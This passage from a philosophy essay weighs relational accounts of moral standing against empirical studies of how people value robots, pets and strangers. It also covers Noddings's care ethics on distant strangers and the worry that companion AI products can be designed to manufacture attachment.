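Richard Topolski and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, gave more than 500 people a similar choice. They asked them to imagine a bus about to hit a dog and a person, only one of whom they could save. The dog was either the participant's own or somebody else's, and the person ranged from a foreign tourist to a close relative. About 40 per cent said they would save their own dog rather than the tourist. Far fewer said they would save a dog they didn't know, or let a close relative die to save a dog.

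These answers depend on ties, as relationalists would expect, but partiality explains them just as well. A man who saves his own dog may agree that the tourist matters more and that the tourist's widow would be right to be furious with him. The researchers asked what people would do, not whom they would wrong by doing it. Even if the answers did measure moral standing, we would still need to know what a 60 to 40 split implies about it.

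In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked participants whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. Participants were more reluctant to sacrifice the humanlike robot than the machinelike one, and even more reluctant when a story gave it feelings. The Outline, an online magazine, covered what appears to be this study under a heading about people's willingness to let strangers die for "their robot pals", and said that a robot's hunger moved participants more than its ability to reason.

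The phrase "robot pals" is misleading, because the participants had no history with these robots and were responding to what they took the robots to be like. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), about a thousand participants judged descriptions of AI systems that varied in eleven features. A humanlike body and sociable behaviour, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, most affected how wrong they thought it would be to harm the system. These are roughly the features Jecker and Atuire value in Klara, and also the ones a manufacturer would add to a robot to sell it.

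A name or a story can change how people treat a robot even when the robot stays the same. In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), Coeckelbergh describes an experiment by Kate Darling, a researcher on human–robot interaction. Darling asked people to strike a small robot, and they hesitated significantly longer if she had introduced it with a personal name or a lifelike backstory. If their hesitation tracked moral standing, Darling could have raised the robot's standing by inventing a name or backstory for it.

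*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) compares how people reacted to the abuse of several robots and the reasons they gave. When the robot was six-legged and looked like a spider, people argued about whose property it was and whether it could feel. Many treated an animal-like robot as a stand-in for a living creature. When the robot was humanoid, people talked more about what the abuse revealed about the abuser. So even when the robot looked most like us, people who condemned the abuse were often thinking about the human who committed it. This fits Müller's view that how we treat objects can be relevant to how others judge us, whether or not the objects have standing.

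In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (2021), Joshua Rottman and colleagues report a preference that is harder to excuse. Across three studies with 985 participants in all, more than a third gave more moral worth to animals and nature than to people from marginalised or stigmatised groups. These participants also tended to attribute more mind to animals and less to the people in those groups. The finding resembles Waytz and Epley's claim that people with close friends are readier to disregard strangers, though here participants favoured animals and nature rather than friends.

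A few of Rottman's participants may have had good reasons for their rankings, since an ecosystem supports many lives. But suppose one of them ranked a forest above homeless people because he thought homeless people hardly feel anything. We would want to correct him, and we could not do so by counting how many others agreed. Yet if people's attitudes confer moral standing, his ranking helps determine how much homeless people matter.

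Such studies can show that ties, names and faces influence whom people care about, but this supports only the modest reading of relationalism. Researchers who study how relationships affect moral judgement warn in an article on the technology site Stuff that people's sensitivity to relationships does not mean they ought to be sensitive to them. The studies are still useful because, if Mamak is right, people who design rescue procedures should know how easily a robot with large eyes could delay someone on a staircase.

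### Distant strangers

People rarely have to choose between saving a robot and saving a man from a burning building, but they often make smaller choices of this kind. Ines spent 60 euros on Hubert's new battery, and a charity could have used the money to feed people she will never meet. An ethics that starts from close relationships has trouble explaining what, if anything, she owes those people. As Sætra notes, critics routinely object that traditional care ethics cannot extend rights to strangers.

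Nel Noddings, whose early care ethics Metz rejects, accepted much of this in *Caring* (1984). She argued that she was not obliged to care for starving children in faraway countries, because they could not respond to her care unless she abandoned people nearer home. This claim about obligation doesn't imply that the children lack moral standing. But it makes little practical difference to the children whether people in rich countries think they do not count or merely that they are too far away.

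Noddings's view gives the right answer in the fire case. She thought that a stranger who turns up in need has a claim on us, so Walter, who is lying at Ines's feet, has a claim on her. Hubert cannot receive care, and Noddings thought that we have no ethical relation to things, however much we treasure them. Her view therefore avoids the over-inclusion objection and has difficulty only with strangers we do not encounter. If Walter had been in a building across the city, Ines would have had no duty to care for him in Noddings's sense.

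Noddings later gave more importance to "caring about" people we cannot care for in person. In *Starting at Home* (2002), she treated this weaker concern as a basis for justice, since it can move us to support institutions that help distant people. This answers much of the practical complaint. It also suggests that Ines should care about distant strangers before she has any relationship with them, and the most natural reason is that their hunger already matters.

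### Companions designed for attachment

The discussion so far has taken people's ties as given, but a company can create or strengthen them. Suppose that Hubert's manufacturer releases an update that makes Hubert wish Ines good night and ask how she slept, and her tie to it goes from 7 to 9. On the own-ties and total-ties rules, the manufacturer has raised Hubert's moral standing, and it can do so again next year. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* lists this potential for exploitation among its objections to the social-relational approach.

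*Dangerous liaisons* extends the worry by asking how such products affect human moral standing. Some philosophers say that human standing, too, derives from the practices through which people come to respect and value one another. But designers make social AI display the traits and imitate the forms of interaction that we think important in other people. If they succeed, people will respond to it morally, as they do to one another.

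Someone who derives human standing from these practices must then decide whether the imitation counts. If it does, a company can mass-produce moral standing, and nothing about human relationships makes them special. If it doesn't, something besides the interaction must distinguish a real relationship from an imitation, perhaps that both parties to a real one have something to lose in it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a description of AI companionship as "cruel" because these products promise intimacy but leave no room for genuine reciprocity. That is a good account of what is wrong with them, and it depends on there being nobody on the other side who could reciprocate.

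*Dangerous liaisons* argues, fairly, that social AI also causes trouble for property-based accounts, because a machine that displays signs of suffering makes it harder to find out what suffers. But a defender of such an account can say that someone fooled by the display is mistaken about the machine. A relationalist who relies on people's actual responses cannot easily say this, because the person's response was genuine.

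The effect on people like Walter may be worse than the confusion about machines. Suppose everyone in the building gets a companion that is always home, never bored and never short of money. His neighbours are no more hostile to him than before, but they have even less reason to knock on his door. If his moral standing comes from their dealings with him, he now has less of it because they prefer other company.
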